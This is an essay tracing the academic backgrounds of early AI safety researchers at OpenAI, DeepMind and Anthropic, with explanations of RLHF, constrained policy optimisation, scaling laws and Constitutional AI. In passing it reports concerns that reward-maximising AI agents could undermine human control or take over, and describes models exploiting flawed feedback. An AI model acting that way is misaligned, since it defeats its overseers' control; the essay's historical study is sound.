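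A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. For example, if the current model is twice as likely as the original to write a particular answer, the penalty is β times 0.69. The clipping and the penalty serve different purposes, and early RLHF on language models used both.

Schulman told Manke that the first version of RLHF resembling the modern method appeared in a paper by OpenAI's safety team, with Christiano as first author, on Atari games and simulated robots. The paper came out in June 2017, a month before PPO, and used TRPO for the robots. The team later applied the idea to summarising text. Schulman said he "decided to jump on the bandwagon" around the time GPT-3 finished training, in 2020. The reinforcement learning team he led then used RLHF to develop ChatGPT.

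Berkeley research mattered to early alignment work, but that is weak evidence about where safety staff came from, because anyone can use a published algorithm. Schulman wrote the PPO paper with Wolski, Prafulla Dhariwal, Alec Radford and Oleg Klimov, and only he had a Berkeley or Stanford doctorate. Dhariwal had been an undergraduate at MIT the year before.

### Who went into safety

None of the eight people in the core count had safety as his stated job in January 2017. McGrew worked on robotics, and Abbeel, Chen and Duan on reinforcement learning. Christiano and Amodei, the two people on the roster most closely associated with safety, are only in the wide count, and neither had trained in reinforcement learning at Berkeley.

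They also came to the project by a different route. In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman writes that his friends Amodei and Chris Olah recommended things to read when he was new to AI, and that he knew Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt from college. Amodei, Olah and Christiano were at the 2015 dinner in Menlo Park where the guests discussed what sort of organisation could make AI beneficial. Brockman also mentions "a few others" without naming them, so Abbeel may have been there. But Brockman's friendships were enough to bring in safety-minded people without help from Abbeel's lab.

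Brockman's account is also a reason not to assume that the early staff were indifferent to safety. When he asked Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, what the planned lab was for, Altman answered, "To build safe human-level AI". But people could join with that aim and work on robots, so a count of safety staff has to be based on the work they did.

Three of the eight, Abbeel, Chen and Duan, soon left and in 2017 founded the robotics firm Covariant, at first called Embodied Intelligence, with Tianhao Zhang, another of Abbeel's Berkeley students. Amazon hired Abbeel, Chen and Duan in 2024. Karpathy went to Tesla in 2017 to work on self-driving cars. Ho became known for his research on image generation.

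Two of the eight later led safety work at OpenAI. Sutskever co-led the Superalignment team from July 2023, but his link to Stanford is the two-month postdoc. Schulman is the only person on the January 2017 roster who clearly went from doctoral work on reinforcement learning at Berkeley to a senior safety post.

Schulman moved into alignment late, apparently through his work on RLHF. He told Manke in 2023 that an AI takeover was something to be "very careful about" but "quite unlikely", because models at the time had no long-term goals. By July 2024 he was head of alignment science, according to *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported his departure that August in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*. He went to Anthropic to work on alignment, left after about six months, and in February 2025 joined Thinking Machines Lab,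 a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

Schulman was still discussing frontier research in public in September 2026, when Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, introduced him and two other guests as researchers at "the openish companies". The introduction doesn't name Schulman's employer, so the firmest date for his post at Thinking Machines is still early 2025. A count of only jobs with alignment as their stated purpose would include him for less than a year. Including his work on RLHF for ChatGPT would add several years.

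Joshua Achiam is a better example of someone who went from Abbeel's lab into safety, because safety research was his job at OpenAI from the start. He joined after the January 2017 roster, as an intern that summer, and became a full-time employee in December. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, names Abbeel as Achiam's advisor and safe exploration as his subject. Safe exploration means letting a program try things out without doing serious damage while it learns, and it was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

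Achiam's work built directly on Schulman's. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), by Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Abbeel, adds a second limit to TRPO. The program receives a reward for doing its task and a separate score, called a cost, for each unsafe event, such as a robot running into a forbidden area. Each update is meant to increase the reward while keeping the expected total cost below a chosen level and the new policy close to the old one. A program trained only on reward might learn to collide with things any number of times if that made it faster. The cost limit is meant to prevent this.

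At OpenAI, Achiam continued this research with Amodei and Alex Ray. In 2019 the three published a set of test environments for safe exploration. Ray, who was also on the January 2017 roster, had a degree in textile engineering from North Carolina State University and had built radio encryption systems for small satellites.

In 2018 Achiam told Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, that racing to build artificial general intelligence would sacrifice safety, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues commemorated the exchange by giving Achiam a golden donkey trophy, according to 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026). The trophy appeared in court in 2026, when Achiam testified for OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

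He was a safety research scientist until September 2024, when he took over the new Mission Alignment team. On 11 February 2026 he became chief futurist, studying how AI might change society. 吕 reported that the post had no power to review new products before release. His last working day was 24 July 2026.

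## The first safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2016 to 2020

Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving led much of OpenAI's early alignment research. Each had a tie to Berkeley or Stanford, though not through an AI group. DeepMind's safety researchers in London worked on the same problems and sometimes co-wrote papers with OpenAI's researchers. Nearly all of the DeepMind researchers had trained at universities other than Berkeley and Stanford.

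### Christiano, Amodei and Irving before OpenAI

Christiano studied mathematics at MIT and then joined Berkeley's theory group, according to *Paul Christiano*, a profile by METR, an AI evaluation non-profit he used to advise. Theoretical computer scientists mostly prove what algorithms can and can't achieve. When Christiano joined OpenAI, Brockman mentioned that Christiano had won best paper and best student paper awards at STOC, one of the field's main conferences.

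In his dissertation, Christiano studied systems that learn from their users when some of the users lie. For example, an online marketplace might recommend whichever merchants get good reviews. A dishonest merchant can pay for praise, and an ordinary learning algorithm may then recommend that merchant because it optimizes only for good reviews. Christiano designed algorithms under which honest users do almost as well as if they had known from the start who else was honest and had pooled their data. In the simplest case, each honest user's extra loss is at most roughly proportional to √(kα), where k is the number of decisions per user and α is the fraction of dishonest users. Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles this limit, so the limit on extra loss per decision halves.

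Christiano's dissertation, though theoretical, resembles RLHF in that people's feedback defines the system's objective and the designer has to worry about feedback that is wrong. But the dissertation consists of algorithms and proofs, whereas his best-known work at OpenAI involved experiments on neural networks.

Paul Christiano was already working on AI safety at Berkeley, with outside funding. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, listed a recommended grant of $50,000 from the Future of Life Institute for a project on how people can keep control of AI systems when human control becomes more limiting and expensive. Berkeley gave him technical training, but his interest in safety may well have come from somewhere else.

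Amodei came to AI from biophysics, after a Princeton doctorate and a postdoc at Stanford's medical school, and got his early machine learning experience in industry. When OpenAI introduced him in 2016, it said he had been a lead author on Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system from the Chinese search company Baidu, and had then worked at Google Brain.

Irving has a Stanford doctorate in computer science, but his doctoral research was on simulating physical materials. His advisor was Ron Fedkiw, whose group develops methods for animating water, cloth and other solids and fluids. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* lists jobs at the film studios Pixar and Weta Digital and screen credits on *Ratatouille*, *WALL·E*, *Up* and *Tintin*. He later co-led a Google Brain project on neural networks that prove theorems, then moved to OpenAI, where he ran the Reflection team.

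The counts go by department, so Irving is in the core count and Christiano only in the wide count, although Christiano's doctorate, on learning algorithms, was much closer to AI than Irving's. Counting by subject instead would put Christiano in the core count and Irving only in the wide count.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described a joint project of the two labs. They wanted to train programs on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a score. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, for instance, but anyone can watch two attempts and choose the better one. Their method has three parts:

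1. The program acts in a video game or a simulated robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long. A person marks which clip is better or calls them equal, and can skip a pair that is too hard to compare.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, trains on the comparisons collected so far, so that it gives higher scores to the clips people preferred.

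All three run at the same time. Each change in the predictor changes how the program behaves, and the new behaviour supplies new clips to compare.

The third part needs a rule that connects scores to choices. For two clips, A and B, the rule is:

P(person prefers A) = exp(R_A) ÷ ( exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) )

R_A is the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment of clip A, and R_B is the same sum for clip B. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power, so its result is always positive.

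Suppose the predictor gives clip A a total score of 3 and clip B a total score of 2. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) about 7.4, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 20.1 ÷ 27.5, or 73%. Training penalises the predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. In the second case, training reduces the penalty by raising B's score relative to A's.

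Only the difference between the totals matters. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, so comparisons can't show whether a clip is good in absolute terms. The researchers therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings used to estimate who will win.

People also make mistakes when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person chooses at random 10% of the time. This changes the prediction in the example to 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or about 71%, and caps predictions at 95%. One careless click on an easy pair therefore has a limited effect on the predictor.

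On eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons for each, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that had access to the true score. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the program did better than one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q\*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

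The project's main advance was to lower the cost of learning rewards from people's comparisons, which earlier researchers had done only on much simpler tasks. People judged less than 1% of the program's behaviour, or about 0.1% according to the later conference version by Christiano and colleagues. They estimated the cost for an Atari game at about $36 of human labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 of computing.

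They also found that when they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the predictor learned only part of what people wanted, a problem that has remained important. In Pong, one program learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies were extremely long. Fresh comparisons helped because people could mark down the new behaviour.

Christiano still worries about training for reward, and the systems are now far more capable. In September 2026, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) warned that training AI agents to get as much reward as they can might lead them to undermine human control. In November, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he was still on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but his main job is elsewhere. As of August, MATS's *Paul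 Christiano* listed him as executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded, and as a technical adviser to a US government AI centre.

### From games to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. They proceeded as follows:

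1. The model wrote four continuations or summaries for each piece of text, and workers from the data-labelling company Scale AI picked the best.
2. The researchers trained a reward predictor on these choices. It started as a copy of the language model, because it had to understand text in order to judge it.
3. They trained the language model with PPO, Schulman's algorithm, to score highly with the predictor, and penalised it for drifting too far from the original.
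4. For summaries, they kept collecting choices from the improved model and retrained the predictor 19 more times.

The rule for two clips extends to four texts. The chance that a person picks a particular text is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first text has a 61% chance.

Training the model to continue passages from books in a more cheerful or more descriptive style took only about 5,000 human choices. Workers preferred the cheerful version to the original model's text 88% of the time, and the descriptive version 86%.

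Training the model to summarize took 60,000 human choices. Workers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. These figures overstate the quality of the summaries, because the model mostly copied. Whole sentences from the source made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries. Workers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news articles.

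Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries and judged 26 and 29 of them accurate, compared with eight and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But accuracy doesn't explain why workers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers were checking mainly for copying, because that is quick to check. OpenAI conceded in its announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that the workers' preferences "did not always match our own".

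People also disagreed about which of four texts was best. Two researchers picked the same text about 60% of the time, and a researcher and a worker did so about 40% of the time. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement. This disagreement was one reason Irving wanted to hire social scientists.

A code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored whatever people would like least. The same bug reversed the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told workers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

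Much of the difficulty in 2019 was practical. The researchers had to connect a large language model, a training algorithm and a supply of human judgments, and a bug in any part could ruin the whole run. This required good engineers, who did not particularly need doctorates.

### Where the authors trained

Eleven people wrote the two papers. The table gives the employer printed on the first version of each.

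| Author | Paper | Employer | Doctoral study or postdoc | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Both | OpenAI | Berkeley, theory group | Wide only |
| Dario Amodei | Both | OpenAI | Princeton, then a Stanford postdoc | Wide only |
| Tom Brown | Both | None given in 2017, OpenAI in 2019 | None known | Neither |
| Jan Leike | 2017 | DeepMind | Australian National University | Neither |
| Shane Legg | 2017 | DeepMind | Lugano | Neither |
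| Miljan Martic | 2017 | DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2019 | OpenAI | Stanford, computer science | Core |
| Alec Radford | 2019 | OpenAI | None known | Neither |
| Daniel Ziegler | 2019 | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2019 | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jeffrey Wu | 2019 | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |

For the 2017 paper, the core count is zero of six and the wide count is two of six, or 33%. If Martic had studied at one of the two universities, the core count could be as high as 17% and the wide count 50%. The wide count includes both authors listed at OpenAI but neither Leike nor Legg of DeepMind.

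Brown is hard to classify. OpenAI announced him as permanent staff in January 2017, but the first version of the paper listed no employer for him, and the conference version listed Google Brain. He was back at OpenAI by 2019. Without him, the wide count for the 2017 roster would rise to two of five, or 40%.

The 2017 paper counts as OpenAI's under the first-author rule that Delaney and colleagues used, although half its authors worked at DeepMind. In 2018 Leike and Legg wrote a follow-up on Atari games with two DeepMind colleagues and OpenAI's Irving and Amodei. It would count as DeepMind's under the same rule.

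For the 2019 paper, the core count is at least one of eight (13%) and the wide count at least three of eight (38%). Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement gives the backgrounds of Ziegler, Stiennon and Wu, so the core count could be as high as 50% and the wide count 75%, depending on where they studied. These ranges are too broad to show how much OpenAI relied on the two universities' AI groups.

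The three known links are more informative than the percentages. They are through a theory group, a medical school and a computer graphics group, so a search limited to alumni of BAIR and the Stanford AI Lab would miss three of the people who shaped OpenAI's early alignment research.

One likely reason is that few doctoral students in AI were working on safety in 2016, so a lab that wanted people who already cared about the subject had to hire them from other fields. Brockman's friendships with Christiano and Amodei mattered too. Both explanations fit the evidence, and in both, Berkeley and Stanford played little part in getting these people interested in AI safety.

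### DeepMind's team in London

Three of DeepMind's early safety researchers studied under Marcus Hutter, who is known for AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reinforcement learning program that would need unlimited computing power to run. Legg, one of the company's three founders, earned his doctorate under Hutter at the University of Lugano in Switzerland. Hutter later moved to the Australian National University, where he supervised Leike and Tom Everitt before they joined DeepMind.

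Leike spent six months as a postdoc at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford before joining DeepMind. Victoria Krakovna, who also joined DeepMind, had a Harvard doctorate in statistics and had helped found the Future of Life Institute, which later supported Christiano's research.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), by DeepMind researchers, continued the work of the 2017 paper. It set out a plan for tasks that are too hard for people to judge unaided. Researchers would train AI assistants on people's judgments of easier tasks, then use the assistants to help people judge harder ones. Like Irving's debate scheme, the plan was meant to keep human feedback useful as AI systems improved.

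That paper has six authors: Leike, Everitt, Legg, Martic, Vishal Maini and David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Montréal. None of them is known to have been a doctoral student or postdoc at Berkeley or Stanford. Martic's and Maini's backgrounds are uncertain, so the combined feeder share for the two universities is between zero and two of six (33%). Adding Krakovna would lower the maximum to 29%.

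Irving is an exception from late in the period. He left OpenAI for DeepMind after the 2019 paper and led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, he recalled in *Why I joined AISI* when he moved to the British government's AI safety institute in 2024. By August 2026, according to the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he was chief scientist at Resolution, a new group he had co-founded to study how to align superintelligent AI. Rohin Shah, another exception, came to DeepMind from Berkeley only at the end of the period.

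London's distance from California probably explains part of the difference between the two labs, but not all of it, because DeepMind also recruited people who had studied far away, Leike and Everitt in Australia and Krakovna in Massachusetts. Legg and Hutter's shared interest in the theory of very capable AI is a more specific reason for hiring Hutter's students.

The absence of Berkeley and Stanford alumni from DeepMind's team may also mean little. The two universities award about 4% of American doctorates in computer science. If DeepMind had picked five people at random from everyone with such a doctorate, it would have had about an 82% chance of picking nobody from either. Including universities outside the United States would raise that chance. DeepMind's team is what one would expect if the two universities had no special advantage there, but OpenAI's needs some explanation.

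DeepMind nevertheless clearly shows that early lab safety teams did not all come from Berkeley and Stanford. Its researchers helped develop RLHF, but none of those on the 2017 paper are known to be alumni of either university. Hutter, a professor in Canberra, had trained three of the early team.

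## Anthropic's first alignment staff and OpenAI's after the split, 2021 to 2022

OpenAI's early alignment group largely broke up in the winter of 2020–21. Eight people had written the 2019 paper on training GPT-2 from human preferences. When OpenAI published its best-known alignment paper in March 2022, Jeffrey Wu was the only one of the eight who had co-written it and still worked there. Amodei and Brown had left to start Anthropic, Christiano was running his own research centre, and Irving was at DeepMind.

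### Who left for Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement of 29 December 2020 named only Dario Amodei and said the new project would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Most of the other names come from *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread in which readers pooled what they had heard. Jack Clark and Chris Olah had announced their departures on Twitter. One commenter passed on a report that Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann had also left. Another found on LinkedIn that Daniela Amodei had left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February.

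Some of this was second-hand, but Anthropic's first papers, from a year later, support the names. Nine of the ten people co-wrote those papers, all except Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market flotation, counts seven founders, the two Amodeis and "five other co-founders". Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, names all seven and says three of them hold doctorates. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, also counts Mann as a co-founder.

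| Founder | Doctoral study or postdoc | Earlier work | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Princeton, then a Stanford postdoc | Baidu, Google Brain | Wide only |
| Daniela Amodei | None known | Stripe | Neither |
| Tom Brown | None known; studied at MIT | Start-ups, Google Brain | Neither |
| Jack Clark | None known | Journalism | Neither |
| Jared Kaplan | Harvard (physics), then a postdoc at Stanford's SLAC laboratory | Professor at Johns Hopkins | Wide only |
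| Sam McCandlish | Stanford (physics) | Academic physics | Wide only |
| Chris Olah | None; no degree | Google Brain | Neither |

The core count is zero of seven and the wide count is three of seven (43%). Kaplan is easy to miss because short biographies tend to mention only Harvard. SLAC is a particle physics laboratory that Stanford runs for the US Department of Energy, and not counting it as part of the university would lower the wide count to two of seven (29%). Including Mann, who has no known doctorate, would instead make the wide count three of eight (38%).

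### Physics as a way into the labs

McCandlish and Henighan both have Stanford doctorates in physics, on subjects that have little to do with neural networks. McCandlish worked on quantum gravity, using pencil-and-paper mathematics about the geometry of space. Henighan was an experimentalist who fired very short X-ray pulses at crystals to study how their atoms vibrate.

Their physics training was useful for measuring how language models improve with size. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown, Dario Amodei and five OpenAI colleagues published a paper on what they called scaling laws. They trained many models of different sizes and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the results followed a simple rule:

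L(N) = (N₀ ÷ N)^0.076

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant the researchers fitted to the measurements. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a 16% fall. On logarithmic axes the points lie on a straight line, and extending it forecasts the loss of models nobody has built yet.

Physicists often look for rules like this in measurements that span many orders of magnitude. They also tend to be comfortable with mathematics and large computations, and there are fewer permanent academic jobs than physicists who want them. So it isn't surprising that a lab working on scaling hired several.

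Kaplan's own contacts probably also influenced Anthropic's hiring. Yuntao Bai, an early Anthropic researcher with a Princeton doctorate, had written physics papers with Nima Arkani-Hamed, Kaplan's doctoral advisor at Harvard. Sandipan Kundu, who had joined by the end of 2022, had written physics papers with Kaplan while a postdoc at Johns Hopkins. Neither trained at Berkeley or Stanford. If Anthropic had an academic feeder in its first two years, it was more likely the field of theoretical physics than any one university.

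### What Anthropic's first papers did

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for simple ways to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless. The simplest was to put a long prompt of 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant in front of every question. This made large models noticeably better on tests of those three qualities without making them less capable. They could also train a model to behave as if the prompt were there, by minimising the KL divergence between its predictions without the prompt and the original model's predictions with it.

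They then compared learning from rankings with imitating good examples. Rankings worked much better when answers varied in quality, as with summaries. There was little difference when an answer could only be right or wrong, such as code that either passes or fails its tests.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced people's judgments about harmful answers with a model's own. The method has five steps:

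1. Researchers give a harmful request to a model that has been trained only to be helpful.
2. They ask the model to criticise its answer according to a written principle, then to rewrite it. They can repeat this several times with different principles.
3. They train a model on the rewritten answers.
4. That model writes two answers to each of many harmful requests, and another model picks the one that fits a principle better.
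5. They train a reward predictor on these choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness, and use it for reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

About ten principles replaced tens of thousands of human labels. In tests, workers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmfulness, partly because it explained its objections to a request, while the older ones were evasive.

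In the interpretability paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried to work out the exact computation inside very small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Their transformers had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. They also removed part of the usual design, keeping only the attention heads, which copy information from one word to another.

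With no layers, a model can only predict the next word from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, it can also use a single earlier word. In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found what they called induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose the unusual name "Zelda Quimby" has already appeared, and "Zelda" now appears again. A head in the first layer has tagged "Quimby" with the word before it. A head in the second layer finds the word tagged "Zelda", which is "Quimby", and raises its probability. This takes two layers because the first must add the tags before the second can use them.

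### Counting the authors

The 2021 alignment paper lists 22 authors, all of whom are also among the 25 listed on the interpretability paper published three weeks later. The other three are Neel Nanda, Tom Conerly and Liane Lovitt. The lists therefore reflect the backgrounds of most of Anthropic's technical staff, plus a few others such as Clark, and can't be used to compare alignment researchers with interpretability researchers.

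In their paper's credits, Askell and colleagues mark six people as core researchers: Askell, Bai, Anna Chen, Dawn Drain, Deep Ganguli and Mann. Kaplan, the paper's contact, brings the total to seven. Elhage and colleagues mark Nelson Elhage, Nanda and Catherine Olsson as core researchers, and say that Olah led the project. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, recorded after he had left Anthropic, Nanda also gives special credit to Olah, Elhage and Olsson.

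The table gives the number of people confirmed in each count, followed by the share as a range, because some people's backgrounds are unknown. The last two rows cover OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

| Roster | People | Core count | Wide count | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, all authors | 22 | 0 (0–36%) | 5 (23–59%) | 8 |
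| Askell and colleagues, core researchers and Kaplan | 7 | 0 (0–29%) | 1 (14–43%) | 2 |
| Elhage and colleagues, all authors | 25 | 0 (0–40%) | 5 (20–60%) | 10 |
| Elhage and colleagues, core researchers and Olah | 4 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 |
| Bai and colleagues, all authors | 51 | 1 (2–61%) | 9 (18–76%) | 30 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, all authors | 20 | 1 (5–45%) | 4 (20–60%) | 8 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, main authors still at OpenAI | 8 | 0 (0–50%) | 1 (13–63%) | 4 |

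The five people in the wide count for the 2021 papers are Dario Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and Jackson Kernion, who was a doctoral student in philosophy at Berkeley. Public sources clearly identify the doctoral subjects of nine of the alignment paper's authors. Five studied physics or biophysics, two philosophy, two neuroscience and none computer science.

On the alignment side, Askell has a doctorate in philosophy and Ganguli has one in neuroscience, both from New York University. Ganguli had also been research director at Stanford HAI, but he didn't train at Stanford, so he is in neither count.

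None of the four leading interpretability researchers had a doctorate. Elhage was a software engineer, Nanda had a mathematics degree from Cambridge, Olsson had left a neuroscience doctorate at New York University, and Olah had no degree. The subject was too new for any university group to have trained people for it, and Olah had largely invented the approach at Google Brain and OpenAI.

The credits also weaken the case for counting the Stanford physicists as safety staff. Elhage and colleagues list McCandlish, with Brown and Kaplan, as a leader of the work on training large models, and Henighan as one of two people who ran the computing cluster. Askell and colleagues also list Henighan as a core contributor to infrastructure. McCandlish and Henighan made the safety research possible, and McCandlish contributed ideas to the interpretability paper. But a strict count of people whose main job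 in 2021 was alignment or interpretability would probably exclude both, though Henighan later moved into interpretability.

The figures for Bai and colleagues are the least useful, because doctoral records are hard to establish for 30 of the 51 authors. Many were engineers, so the true shares are probably closer to the bottom of the ranges than the top.

### OpenAI's alignment team after the departures

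Christiano announced in a forum thread in January 2021 that he had left OpenAI. One reader wondered what alignment research remained there, and another replied that Jan Leike had just arrived from DeepMind to lead it. By March 2022, Leike and Ryan Lowe, who had a doctorate from McGill University, led the alignment team together.

The team's main project was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts. The researchers trained the model on the examples, then used the rankings for RLHF. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred an InstructGPT model of the same size as GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, compared with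 41% for GPT-3.

The method came straight from the 2017 and 2019 papers, but almost all the people were new. Ouyang and colleagues describe the work as a project of the alignment team and mark nine of the 20 authors as the main ones. They note that Christiano, one of the nine, had since moved to the Alignment Research Center and that Askell, another of the 20, had gone to Anthropic. Without these two, the roster for March 2022 has 18 people, with one in the core count (6%) and three in the wide count (17%).

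Schulman, who wasn't a main author, is the one in the core count. The other two are Long Ouyang and Katarina Slama. Ouyang earned his Stanford doctorate in psychology, working on programs that choose the most informative experiment to run on people. That work is fairly close to the problem of learning what people want from a limited number of their judgments, and it is the sort of background Irving had asked for in 2019. Slama has a Berkeley doctorate in neuroscience.

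Among the eight main authors still at OpenAI, Ouyang is the only one with a confirmed link to either university. Leike and Lowe trained elsewhere, as did Carroll Wainwright, who studied physics at UC Santa Cruz. The other four authors' universities are unknown. OpenAI's rebuilt team may have relied less on Berkeley and Stanford than the one it replaced, but those four could reverse that comparison.

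### How much a count of computer scientists misses

One explanation for Stanford's low core counts is that its early contribution came mainly through physics and cognitive science. The four papers allow a rough test. Together they have nine authors with a confirmed Stanford doctorate, unfinished doctorate or postdoc:

- **Physics:** McCandlish, Henighan, Kaplan, Robert Lasenby and Stanislav Fort
- **Medicine:** Dario Amodei
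- **Psychology:** Ouyang
- **Linguistics:** Sam Bowman
- **Computer science:** Anna Goldie

A count limited to computer science and statistics includes only one of the nine, Goldie, which clearly supports the first half of the explanation. The only evidence for the half about cognitive science is Ouyang's case, or Ouyang's and Bowman's if linguistics counts.

The narrow definition also undercounts Berkeley, which has four confirmed authors (Schulman, Christiano, Kernion and Slama) but only Schulman in the core count. Stanford's physicists are the largest group the definition leaves out.

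However, the test is biased towards physicists, because they publish papers that name their university. Some of the people whose background is unknown could belong in the core count, and physics would then look less dominant.

Stanford's share of the credit is also doubtful. Kaplan and Lasenby earned their doctorates at Harvard and Oxford and came to Stanford as postdocs. None of the five went to Stanford physics to learn about AI safety, and McCandlish and Henighan worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic.

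### Shared workplaces and shared universities

All seven founders had worked at OpenAI (The Week, *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders*, 2026). Only three had trained at Stanford, in a medical school, a physics department and a particle physics laboratory, and none had trained at Berkeley. Dario Amodei, Olah and Brown had all worked at Google Brain, where Amodei and Olah were already writing about safety together in 2016.

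The pattern is similar for the alignment paper, which has 22 authors. At least 12 of them (55%) had worked at OpenAI, while five have a confirmed tie to Berkeley or Stanford. All of those five except Kernion had also been at OpenAI.

This comparison is partly circular, since people who leave a company together have all worked there. Comparing the OpenAI researchers who left with those who stayed is more informative. The 2020 scaling paper had ten authors, five of whom went to Anthropic: Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown and Dario Amodei. Four of these five are in the wide count, while none of the five who stayed has a confirmed doctorate or postdoc from either university. Physics and Stanford were therefore associated with leaving. But those four were Amodei and his close collaborators, and Brown, who has no doctorate, left with them. The Week attributes Amodei's departure to disagreements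 over how to develop AI safely.

OpenAI stopped being the main link once Anthropic began to grow. Bai and colleagues' December 2022 paper has 28 authors who were on neither of the 2021 papers. The doctoral backgrounds of eight are easy to establish, and none of those eight is known to have worked at OpenAI. Lasenby, Fort, Bowman and Goldie are in the wide count, and two of these four came through Stanford's language research. Goldie had worked for years at Google Brain with Azalia Mirhoseini, another of the eight, whose doctorate was from Rice University.

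## Berkeley's human-compatible AI and robustness alumni, 2018 to 2026

Unlike Achiam, most of the labs' first safety researchers had not studied safety for a doctorate. From about 2018, more Berkeley students wrote dissertations on problems that the labs' safety teams worked on. Some belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and studied how a machine can learn what people want. Others studied robustness in a looser set of machine learning and computer security groups.

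### Where CHAI's doctoral students went

The September 2026 copy of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) staff page lists 15 former doctoral students. Four work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, five at AI safety non-profits, three on university faculties and three elsewhere. The table adds Scott Emmons, whom CHAI lists as an affiliate, and Erik Jenner and Micah Carroll, whom it still lists as current students. "Probably" in the last column means that the person's papers or research interests suggest safety work but no source names the team.

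| Name | Berkeley doctorate | Latest job found | Date of evidence | Safety staff at a lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Google DeepMind, head of AGI alignment and safety | 2026 | Yes |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | OpenAI, model safety team | September 2026 | Yes |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Unclear |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | OpenAI | September 2026 | Unclear |
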